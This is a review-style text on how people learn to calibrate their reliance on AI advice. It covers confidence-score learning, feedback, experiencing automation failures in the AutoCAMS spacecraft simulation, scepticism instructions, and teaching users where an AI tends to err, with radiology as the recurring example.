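Two hundred people recruited online each completed 50 trials. In each trial, the participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's choice of the most common colour and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10 per cent. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could beat chance only by working out how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four mappings from confidence to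 accuracy.

| Mapping | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted only 19 per cent of its wrong answers but 92 per cent of its right ones, so they had not simply become suspicious. With the standard mapping, acceptance of right answers rose from 72 to 90 per cent and acceptance of wrong ones fell from 48 to 18 per cent, raising d' from about 0.6 to 2.2. Practice with feedback can therefore teach people to tell right answers from wrong ones, which took about nine minutes in this experiment.

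The task was much easier to learn than most real tasks would be. Someone who knew the mapping perfectly could have correctly judged, 97 per cent of the time, whether the AI was right, and few real systems have scores that separate right answers from wrong ones so cleanly. Participants also saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. An analyst whose AI is right 95 per cent of the time would need about 500 cases to see as many.

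Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two changing quantities. Baseline trust, b, is how far a person trusts the AI regardless of its confidence. Sensitivity, w, is how closely the person's trust follows the confidence score. The model uses log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 50 per cent, about 2.20 for 90 per cent and −2.20 for 10 per cent:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of reported confidence

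A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. Lowering b reduces perceived accuracy at every score, which is the right correction for an overconfident AI. A person with a negative w trusts the AI less when its confidence score is higher.

After each trial, the person compares the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with the accuracy they expected. The difference is the prediction error, and it changes both quantities:

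new b = b + learning rate × prediction error

new w = w + learning rate × prediction error × log-odds of reported confidence

Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. If the AI reports 90 per cent confidence, which is 2.20 in log-odds, the log-odds of perceived accuracy are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20, or about 2.12. The person therefore expects the AI to be right with probability 0.89. If the AI is wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both quantities, b falls to 0.439 and w to 0.337. The next time the AI reports 90 per cent confidence, perceived accuracy is about 0.76. If the AI had been right, perceived accuracy would have risen from 0.89 to 0.90.

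The same error raises perceived accuracy at a reported 10 per cent from 0.29 to 0.43, because a lower w makes the person pay less attention to both low and high scores. One confident mistake can therefore make someone temporarily worse at using the scores. Over 50 trials, people corrected for these effects. In the overconfident condition, b fell to −1.9 on average and w rose to between 2.7 and 2.9. A person with those values treats a reported 50 per cent as a 13 per cent chance of being right and a reported 90 per cent as near certainty.

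Li and Steyvers let the learning rates differ after right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after errors (a rate of 0.46) than after successes (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed much faster after successes (0.51) than after errors (0.14). People therefore learned more from whichever outcome showed how the AI's confidence was misleading, which was not always an error.

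Many participants failed to learn the reversed mapping. In trials 31 to 50, 44 per cent of them were still judging the AI correctly no more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with fewer than 15 per cent under each of the other mappings. Their average w had fallen to about zero, so they had stopped using the scores but had not begun to treat high scores as a sign of error. Those who did learn reached an average w of −2.15, and their sensitivity changed about 30 times as fast after errors as that of those who did not. This difference does little to explain the failure, since anyone who learns a mapping in 50 trials will have a high learning rate. Hospitals are unlikely to buy a system whose confidence is reversed throughout, but a system could be confidently wrong about one kind of case, such as old surgical scars. A radiologist would then have to unlearn the usual meaning of a high score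 for those cases alone.

### Practice without correct answers

When people don't learn the correct answers, they mostly take the AI's confidence at face value. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, the procedure gave participants no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right. An index of automation bias, which rises as people give up more right answers for wrong advice, was 0.46 when the wrong advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. A second index, which is above 1 when people who were wrong at first reject right advice more often than they accept it, was 6.29 when the right advice came with low confidence and 0.54 when it came with high confidence.

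Participants also found confident advice more useful, rating it 2.48 on a 4-point scale against 1.87 for advice with low confidence. Ratings differed much less between advice whose confidence suited it and advice whose confidence did not (2.21 against 2.09). Fregosi and colleagues think people may have sensed the mismatch. If so, sensing it did little to protect them. Because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, differences between the puzzles may also explain so small a gap.

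Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a milder mismatch between an AI's confidence and its accuracy. Participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time, but its confidence averaged 60, 70 or 80 per cent depending on the group. In the first experiment, 126 people did ten practice cases without learning the correct answers. Only 29 per cent of those with the underconfident AI and 26 per cent of those with the overconfident one then recognised the mismatch, and most thought the confidence scores were about right.

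In a second experiment, another 126 people saw the correct answers during practice and the AI's overall score afterwards. The researchers also told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly, but this didn't improve their decisions in the 30 cases that followed. People with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice 32 per cent of the time, down from 41 per cent in the first experiment, but they rejected right advice 80 per cent of the time, up from 73. The AI's help raised accuracy by 8.0 percentage points in the second experiment and 7.2 in the first, which are too close to show a difference. Participants also trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before. Like the invented course in suspicion, the practice made people more reluctant to accept advice,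 whether it was right or wrong.

Ten cases were probably too few for participants to do better. An AI that was right 80 per cent of the time would get seven or fewer out of ten right in about a third of sets, so even a careful participant couldn't have told from the answers alone that a score of 80 per cent was too high. A ten-point gap reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 65 to 85 cases. The scores also varied by no more than 15 points around their average, so they were much less useful for judging single cases than the scores in Li and Steyvers's task. Participants got feedback and an explicit warning together, so the experiment can't show which caused the extra rejections.

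Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their third experiment, psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them. Some got this advice by discussing the questions with a language model that the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer with half of the groups and for the wrong answer with the other half. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. The table shows how many students it talked out of that answer.

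| | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the gap between 38 and 48 per cent is small enough to be chance, so four mistakes in a row by the model gave students no measurable protection against a false argument. With feedback, students were much more resistant when the model had a bad record. But when it had a good record, 67 per cent of them were open to a false argument, compared with 38 per cent of students without feedback. These students learned from feedback that the model was usually right, but had no practice in recognising when it was wrong.

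In an earlier experiment in the series, a bad record also counted for less when people were unsure. Students again learned the correct answers, and the rate at which an always-wrong model persuaded them fell from 56 to 35 per cent over four discussions. On the fifth question, about which the students had little confidence, the same model persuaded them 61 per cent of the time. Analysts are most likely to want advice when they are unsure. When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong model as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but the two models persuaded them about equally often, 89 and 90 per cent of the time.

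In the third experiment, other students saw only a one-line hint with the AI's answer. After feedback, the hint changed 25 per cent of answers if earlier hints had been right and 6 per cent if earlier hints had been wrong. An AI's mark on a scan is more like a hint than a conversation, so radiologists may be harder to sway than the students who argued with a chatbot.

### Outcomes in expert work

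Analysts seldom get the kind of feedback at work that participants get in laboratory studies. A radiologist who learns an outcome months after reading a scan has to connect it with the AI's recommendation, the AI's confidence and their own first impression, and may not remember any of these. Li and Steyvers expect delay to make learning harder, as do Jones and colleagues, but neither team tested this.

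Analysts' own decisions also determine which outcomes they see. A radiologist who accepts an AI's recommendation to recall a woman for further tests soon learns whether it was right, but one who rejects it finds out only if a cancer appears later. Radiologists therefore discover over-reliance quickly but under-reliance slowly, if at all, so experience on the job could make them too suspicious of a good system. Acting on advice can also change the outcome. If an intelligence officer accepts an AI's warning of an attack and the police prevent the attack, the correct warning may look like a false alarm.

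Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from outcomes that depend on their own decisions. They recruited 223 physicians online for two experiments about an invented disease and an unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 patients, of whom an AI had labelled 30 highly sensitive to the drug and 30 less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

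| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

After 60 patients, physicians still believed that the drug worked better for the group the AI had picked out, and in the second experiment they believed that a useless drug worked. The 105 physicians in the first experiment rated the reliability of the AI's labels at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Vinas and colleagues didn't ask the 118 physicians in the second experiment for this rating.

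The physicians' own choices help explain the first result. At the rates in the table, about 65 per cent of patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 48 per cent of the others, only because physicians treated more of the first group. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the two labels separately among treated and untreated patients, but on average only about 3 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive went untreated. The difference in recovery rates can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment patients recovered equally often under both labels. In that experiment, physicians who treated more patients also rated the drug as more effective, so they may have credited it with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

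The physicians may have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and no one had told them whether the system was validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deference can be sensible in such conditions, but say it doesn't excuse ignoring the recoveries on the screen when rating the drug. The artificial setting makes it hard to say how often this would happen in a clinic, but the study does show that prompt outcomes aren't enough if no single outcome reveals whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers's participants learned whether the AI was right directly after every trial, whereas the physicians had to infer it from dozens of recoveries.

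Trainers can avoid these problems by using old cases with confirmed outcomes. Immediately after each case, they can show whether the AI was right, whatever the trainee decided, and keep a running total for each level of confidence. Biswas and colleagues suggest trying such cumulative summaries when feedback on single cases fails to change people's stated beliefs, though they haven't tested them. In the drug experiments, a table of recovery rates for treated and untreated patients under each label would have shown, with enough patients, that the labels made no difference.

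## Experiencing AI errors during training

An analyst who practises with a reliable AI sees few of its mistakes. Trainers can warn trainees that the AI sometimes fails, or insert wrong advice into the practice cases so that trainees experience failures themselves. Most of the direct evidence on whether experiencing failures works better than being warned about them comes from experiments that psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology published between 2006 and 2012. Their participants were engineering students, and the aid was a simple rule-based program with a short list of possible diagnoses, so the results may not fully apply to, say, radiologists working with machine learning.

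### The simulated spacecraft

The Berlin researchers used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. The system keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions within safe limits and normally needs no help, but occasionally a valve sticks or leaks, or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then turns on an alarm and displays a diagnosis. The participant has to make sure the right repair goes ahead, and the alarm stays on if the repair is wrong. Participants also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking the aid competes with other work.

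Participants can check a diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and disappears again after ten seconds. The program logs every click, so the researchers know which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. They worked out in advance which readings a careful person would need for each fault, and scored checking as the share of these that the participant opened. This score reveals complacency even while the aid is right and failing to check causes no mistakes.

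Before using the aid, participants learned to diagnose faults by hand in a session of about four hours. A lack of knowledge about the system is therefore unlikely to explain any false diagnoses they later accepted.

### Warnings and missed alarms

The first Berlin experiment on training, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), compared people who had encountered false diagnoses during practice with people who had only been told that the aid could fail. In the test that followed, those who had encountered false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked at the readings no more often than the others did when the aid was reporting nothing. In the same test, 21 per cent of participants followed a false diagnosis, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and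 Onnasch, 2012).

Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid gives no alarm when a fault occurs. They told all participants that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of ten faults during practice. These participants wrote down every fault they found, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last. The results exclude one student who ignored the instructions, leaving 23.

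| | Only warned | Warned, and met missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported nothing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

At the first missed fault, a warning without experience did little good. The percentages fit 8 people in 10 against 2 in 11, a large difference, but the experiment was very small. The gap had closed by the second missed fault, presumably because the first had given the warned group the experience it lacked. If so, experiencing failures in training let participants learn from them before the test instead of during it, which matters a great deal if the first fault missed at work is a cancer.

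Experiencing missed faults did not help participants catch the false diagnosis. The aid had missed four faults for one group, two in practice and two in the test, before it gave the false diagnosis, and most of that group still accepted it. Both groups opened on average only 60 per cent of the relevant readings before accepting the aid's diagnoses. Participants who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent among those who missed it. However, they had been no more watchful than the others while the aid reported nothing.

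Participants thus learned about the function that had failed, not the aid as a whole. They learned to check diagnoses after seeing false ones, and to look for unreported faults after the aid had missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues see this as desirable in one respect, because it is what Lee and See call specificity. A person who distrusts only the weak part of a system can keep using the rest. But it also means that training has to include failures of every function. Radiology staff trained only with false marks on healthy tissue may examine marks more carefully but remain just as likely to overlook a cancer in an unmarked part of the image.

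A later experiment with 45 people used another simulated process-control system and added a one-week delay between training and test. One group trained with fully reliable automation, one with automation that misdiagnosed faults, and one with automation that missed them. The people who had trained with missed faults were very prone to automation bias when the system then gave a wrong diagnosis. They may have concluded that any fault the system did report had been diagnosed correctly. Differences in trust between the three groups disappeared during the test.

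In that experiment, wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) likewise found that wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice in a process-control simulation where the aid first failed after a run of correct advice. If a course has time for only one kind of failure, these results are a reason to choose wrong advice, although the balance could differ in screening, where the AI leaves most of the image unmarked.

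### One wrong diagnosis after a run of right ones

Manzey and colleagues ran two further experiments with a newer version of the simulation. In the first, 56 engineering students worked through five 40-minute blocks. A quarter never had an aid. The rest worked by hand in the first and last blocks and with an aid in the three between. One version of the aid only gave a diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated version carried them out once the participant agreed. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before sending a repair order.

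The aid was right 18 times and then wrong once. Despite the warning, 18 of the 42 people who had an aid followed the false diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 people working by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly. The share who followed it didn't differ significantly between the three versions of the aid. Earlier research on how pilots handle in-flight icing had found that a wrong aid did more harm when it recommended an action than when it only described the problem. With 14 people in each group, the Berlin experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

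Before that failure, the aid had clearly helped. Participants with an aid diagnosed close to 100 per cent of faults correctly, compared with 91 per cent for those without, and did so faster. Over the three blocks, they opened fewer of the useful but non-essential readings, and still opened about 93 per cent of the essential ones. (The score of 60 per cent in the 2008 experiment counted all relevant readings, so the two figures are not comparable.) They left checks incomplete mainly on the hardest faults, where a full check meant changing a setting and watching what happened. The group with the most automated aid, which never had to operate the controls during a repair, skipped these steps most often.

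When participants went back to working by hand, their diagnoses were as accurate as in the first block, and faster. The only sign of lost skill was in manually controlling a faulty subsystem. People whose aid had only given diagnoses or listed actions became much better at keeping oxygen within its limits, whereas those whose aid had done the work became slightly worse. People seem to have kept up the skills they went on using. Manzey and colleagues warn that a few hours in a laboratory may understate the effects of months or years of automation.

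The second experiment tested how a single failure affects later reliance on the aid. The 88 participants, again engineering students, all used the most automated aid and heard the same warning. For half of them, the aid's diagnosis of the first fault was wrong. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many participants followed that last diagnosis.

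| Correct diagnoses just before the final failure | No earlier failure | One failure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Experiencing one early failure cut the error rate by more than three-quarters, and Manzey and colleagues conclude that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure to automation bias. However, there were only 11 errors in all, and almost the whole difference comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, 3 people without an earlier failure made the mistake, as did 2 people with one, which is no evidence of protection. The benefit may fade as correct advice accumulates, or these groups may be too small to show it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already described the same 88 people in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two publications report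 one experiment and are not independent evidence.

The click logs are better evidence that the lesson lasted. Over the four half-hour blocks of the long sessions, participants who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the essential readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others, and the gap did not shrink over time. The extra checks did not measurably slow them down.

Trust dropped sharply after the early failure, as one would expect if people update their beliefs by counting successes and failures, and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking stayed high even after trust recovered, so a trust questionnaire at the end of the session would have missed this lasting effect.

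### Why people checked everything and still missed the error

Complacency involves more than checking too little. In the experiment with 56 students, 18 followed the false diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the essential readings. The readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis, and these students had the training to understand them.

A possible explanation comes from the logs, where people who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while people who missed it went at their usual speed. Manzey and colleagues suspected that those who missed it had carried out the check as a routine without taking in what it showed. They compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

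In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers tested the idea by stopping the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asking which readings the person had opened and what these had shown. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the essential readings. Another 4 had opened them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of these 4 said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, 4 had trouble recalling what they had checked.

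The three mistaken reports of normal flow may not reflect what people remembered, because the questions came after the decision. Someone who had just accepted the diagnosis might have inferred from it what the flow should have been. Inattention is still the more likely explanation, because the timing data from the earlier experiment also suggest inattention and don't depend on memory.

A rule such as "always check the image yourself" may therefore make people go through the steps of checking without getting the benefits. A log showing that a radiologist opened every view doesn't show that the radiologist examined them. Trainers could instead require trainees to state what they see before accepting a recommendation, although the Berlin researchers didn't test this. They did find that people who had recently experienced a failure were misled less often. So experiencing failures may improve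 the quality of checks as well as their number, but that group made too few errors to separate the two effects.

### Instructions to stay sceptical

The Berlin warnings were brief, and better-written ones might work better. Peters and Scharlau, at Paderborn University, gave fuller reasons for caution in their experiment with shapes and pictures. They told all participants that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. They also told the sceptical group that some of these errors might be obvious to a human and that intuition is useful for spotting the others.

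The instruction made good advice slightly less useful and gave little or no protection from bad advice. Across all images, AI advice therefore raised d' by 0.85 in the sceptical group and by 0.89 in the other group. The two groups also agreed with the AI at nearly the same rates.

| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers matching right advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
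| Final answers matching wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |

Applied to these pooled rates, the formulas for telling right advice from wrong give a d' of 1.19 with the sceptical instruction and 1.17 without it, and criteria of −0.45 and −0.49. The instruction thus made people very slightly less ready to accept advice and no better at choosing which advice to accept. (These values include cases in which the person would have agreed with the AI anyway.)

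The experiment consisted of four small ones, which used shapes or pictures and took place in a laboratory or online. The instruction helped with shapes in the laboratory, did harm with the same shapes online, and made little difference with pictures. Peters and Scharlau found no pattern in these results and concluded that the effect of such an instruction may fluctuate or not exist.

Participants in both groups also saw many errors while the AI's accuracy was reduced. Peters and Scharlau expected this to teach people to reject wrong advice and so perform better afterwards than before, but d' was about 2.0 both times. The researchers described no feedback during this period, so participants could recognise an error only if they already knew the answer. In the Berlin simulation, by contrast, participants could tell that a repair was wrong because the alarm stayed on. People seem to learn little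 from AI errors unless they find out that the advice was wrong.

Warnings about AI sometimes work. Peters and Scharlau mention an experiment in which a disclaimer reduced over-reliance among learners using a chatbot, and suggest that it may have worked because it stayed on the screen throughout. In another set of experiments, people who learned an AI's error rate were less inclined to follow its wrong suggestions than people who learned its accuracy rate, although the two rates give the same information. A general warning about errors and biases also helped, but people with the AI still made more mistakes than people working without it. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, describes research in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

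### Whether training can prevent automation bias

In their influential 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. The statement about training seems at odds with the Berlin results, which is surprising because Manzey took part in those experiments. Two years later, he and his colleagues recommended considering experience of failures when training people to use decision aids.

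The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means "eliminated". Experience of failures never reduced errors to zero overall. In the experiment on missed alarms, 18.2 per cent of the people who had encountered missed faults during practice still overlooked the first one in the test, and most of the same people then accepted a false diagnosis. But the review's wording is too pessimistic for a hospital that wants to know whether training can make automation bias less common. Instructions have a weak record of reducing it, and experience of failures has a better one, at least for the function that failed and over a few hours.

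A bigger doubt is that the result may not carry over to harder judgements. In the spacecraft simulation, the readings always showed whether a diagnosis was right, and participants knew how to interpret them. They only needed a reason to check properly, and they had one after experiencing a failure. More checking therefore let them reject wrong diagnoses without rejecting right ones. A radiologist who looks again at a suspicious region may see the same ambiguous tissue as before. Experiencing the AI's errors would then probably shift the radiologist's criterion without improving discrimination.

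There seems to be no close replication of the Berlin comparison with a current AI system and working analysts, but recent studies give some idea of the side effects. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) analyses an experiment in which people estimated a probability, saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their estimate. Sometimes a recommendation contradicted a person who was already at least 90 per cent sure, and the person hardly moved. The paper treats this as a sign that the person thought the AI had made an obvious mistake. On the task after such a case, people revised their estimate 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.0 per cent otherwise. They apparently became less willing to use the next piece of advice, whatever its quality. Part of the gap could arise because stubborn people meet this definition more often and revise less in general.

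In healthcare, Strong and colleagues found studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was performing within the expected range. A clinician told that a system is 90 per cent accurate should expect about one error in ten cases, but people may accept that figure in the abstract and still react badly to an actual error.

The choice of errors probably also matters. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system less accurate if it failed on easy tasks than if it failed on hard ones. A trainer who picks glaring mistakes to make the point vividly may therefore create more distrust than the AI deserves. Trainees would also get practice only in catching mistakes they would have noticed anyway.

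Medical authors have begun to recommend this kind of training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis treatment, proposes simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations, alongside habits such as making a first assessment without the AI. This advice comes from the human factors literature, not from a trial. Trainers who follow it must decide how many errors to include. In the Berlin practice session, the aid missed two faults in ten, so trainees were sure to meet failures within an hour. If the AI on the ward fails once in 50 cases, trainees who judge it by such a session will expect ten times as many errors as it makes, unless the trainer also tells them the real rate.

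## Teaching where the AI and the analyst each tend to err

Trainees who are told that an AI fails once in 50 cases know its average reliability, but not when to distrust it. A tutorial can try to improve either estimate in the decision rule: the AI's chance of being right on a particular case, or the analyst's own. Researchers have tested such tutorials mostly on people recruited online, with tasks that need no professional training, so it is uncertain how much the tutorials would help a radiologist.

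An AI's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. A radiologist who knows that a system often mistakes surgical scars for tumours knows part of its boundary. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) credit Bansal and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2019. Bansal's participants formed mental models of where an AI errs by using it. Later researchers asked whether a course could teach people the boundary before they start work.

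### Choosing examples to teach from

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a method for choosing practice cases, which helps a trainer who may have time for nine cases and thousands to choose from. The method assumes that people learn by similarity, so someone who has seen the AI fail on one case will distrust it on similar-looking cases and otherwise keep to old habits.

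The method starts with cases whose answers are known and that were not used to train the AI. For each case, the designer works out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. A computer then considers each case as a possible teaching example and groups it with similar cases. In the strictest version, the same party must do better on every case in the group, so that the example teaches one clear lesson. The computer picks the example whose lesson would prevent the most mistakes, then repeatedly adds the one that would prevent the most of those remaining. Mozannar and his co-authors proved that this set achieves at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size. This guarantee holds only if people generalise from the examples as the proof assumes.

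The training designer needs to know where the trainee errs as well as where the AI errs. In a simulation, artificial learners taught with 30 examples finished 6.4 percentage points short of the best achievable accuracy when the designer had full information. The gap was 13.5 points when the designer had no information about the learners' errors, not much better than the 16.7 points with no teaching. A hospital using this method would therefore need a record of its radiologists' unaided answers on cases with known outcomes.

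The researchers then taught real people, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each teaching example, participants answered the question, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and saw two contrasting cases, one just inside the circle and one just outside it. They then wrote down a rule, such as "the AI is good at questions about musicians." The AI was simulated to be always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest, so the boundary between its strengths and weaknesses was unusually clear.

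The experiment had 150 crowdworkers in three groups of 50. After nine teaching examples, the taught participants answered 15 new questions. They could hand a question to the AI but couldn't see its answer first, whereas untaught participants could see it. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct one. Taught participants averaged 58.2 and untaught participants 57.6, so there was no overall gain. Teaching may have made up for not seeing the AI's answers, but the experiment didn't test what teaching adds when everyone can see them, as analysts usually can.

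Half of the taught participants wrote accurate rules, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. This is weak evidence that the rules helped, because people who are good at spotting patterns may also be good at answering questions. More discouragingly, the AI averaged only 53.4 on the questions that people with accurate rules gave it, compared with 46.7 over all the questions. Applying the rules perfectly would have raised the 53.4 to nearly 100, and these participants had their own notes on the screen. When taught participants answered for themselves, however, they scored 67.6, against 57.6 for untaught ones. They seem to have become better at choosing questions that they could answer than at choosing questions that the AI could.

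A third group learned from examples that an existing explanation technique selected, and only 14 of those 50 people wrote accurate rules. The choice of examples therefore mattered, though the two groups also saw different information with each example.

### Finding regions and describing them in words

Because half of the participants had failed to work out the lesson themselves, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had a computer write it for them. The researchers first recorded how people did a task alone and when, without any training, they chose to use an AI. These records show where people already rely on the AI appropriately, so the lessons can focus on habits that need to change.

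Next, software placed each case in a mathematical space where similar cases lie close together. It then searched for regions where switching habits, to either using the AI or ignoring it, would prevent the most mistakes. Each region had to be large enough to matter but small enough to describe.

A language model then described each region from 15 cases inside it and 5 outside. The software found the outside case that best fitted the description and the inside case that fitted it worst, added both to the examples, and had the model revise the description. For instance, one region contained pictures of empty motorways at night. The first description mentioned motorways, night and weather but not the lack of traffic, because captions rarely mention what is absent. After the software found a busy city street that nearly fitted, the model added that the road was uncongested.

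In each lesson, participants judged a case from a region and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw a description of the region, more cases from it, and how accurate people and the AI were there. They repeated any lesson they had got wrong. All participants, with or without lessons, also saw a card with general facts about the AI. For an AI that detected traffic lights in blurred road pictures, the card listed its accuracy as 78 per cent overall, 90 per cent for pictures with more than five traffic lights, and 62 per cent for pictures with one to four.

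The researchers tested the lessons on this traffic-light task and on multiple-choice exam questions, where the AI was GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. Each traffic-light group had 50 people, who judged 20 pictures each.

| | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
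| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after simpler lessons without descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |
| People with AI and on-screen recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and on-screen recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic-light task, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, and people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. They also used the AI's answer more often, on 25.5 per cent of pictures instead of 16.5 per cent. Greater willingness to accept advice can't explain the whole gain, because someone who always followed the AI would have scored only 79 per cent.

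Whether the descriptions caused the improvement is less clear. The simpler lessons gave people practice and feedback on cases from regions that another method had found. Accuracy after these lessons was only 2.2 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may also have come from people getting better at reading blurred pictures, which would help with or without an AI.

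The lessons didn't help participants on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI was 20 points more accurate than the participants, so there were few kinds of question on which they should have overruled it. It also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and sometimes reported that it couldn't answer, so participants already had some indication of when to distrust it. Without lessons, recommendations on each question to use or ignore the AI seemed to make people slower and less accurate, though the drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

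### When an update moves the boundary

Knowing where an AI errs can become harmful after a software update. Suppose 20 mammograms in 100 show surgical scars, and a radiologist has learned to overrule the AI on those and follow it on the other 80.

| | Right on 80 ordinary images | Right on 20 images with scars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Updated AI | 70 | 19 | 89 |
| Radiologist alone | 68 | 16 | 84 |
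| Radiologist's old habit with the old AI | 76 | 16 | 92 |
| Radiologist's old habit with the updated AI | 70 | 16 | 86 |

The update makes the AI more accurate overall, yet the radiologist's correct answers fall from 92 to 86. The new version makes more mistakes on ordinary images, where the radiologist has learned to trust it, and fewer on scars, where the radiologist still overrules it. Accepting all of its advice would now give 89 correct answers. To do better than 89, the radiologist would have to learn which ordinary images the new version gets wrong. In a second paper from 2019, Bansal and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between an AI's performance and its compatibility with what users have already learned.

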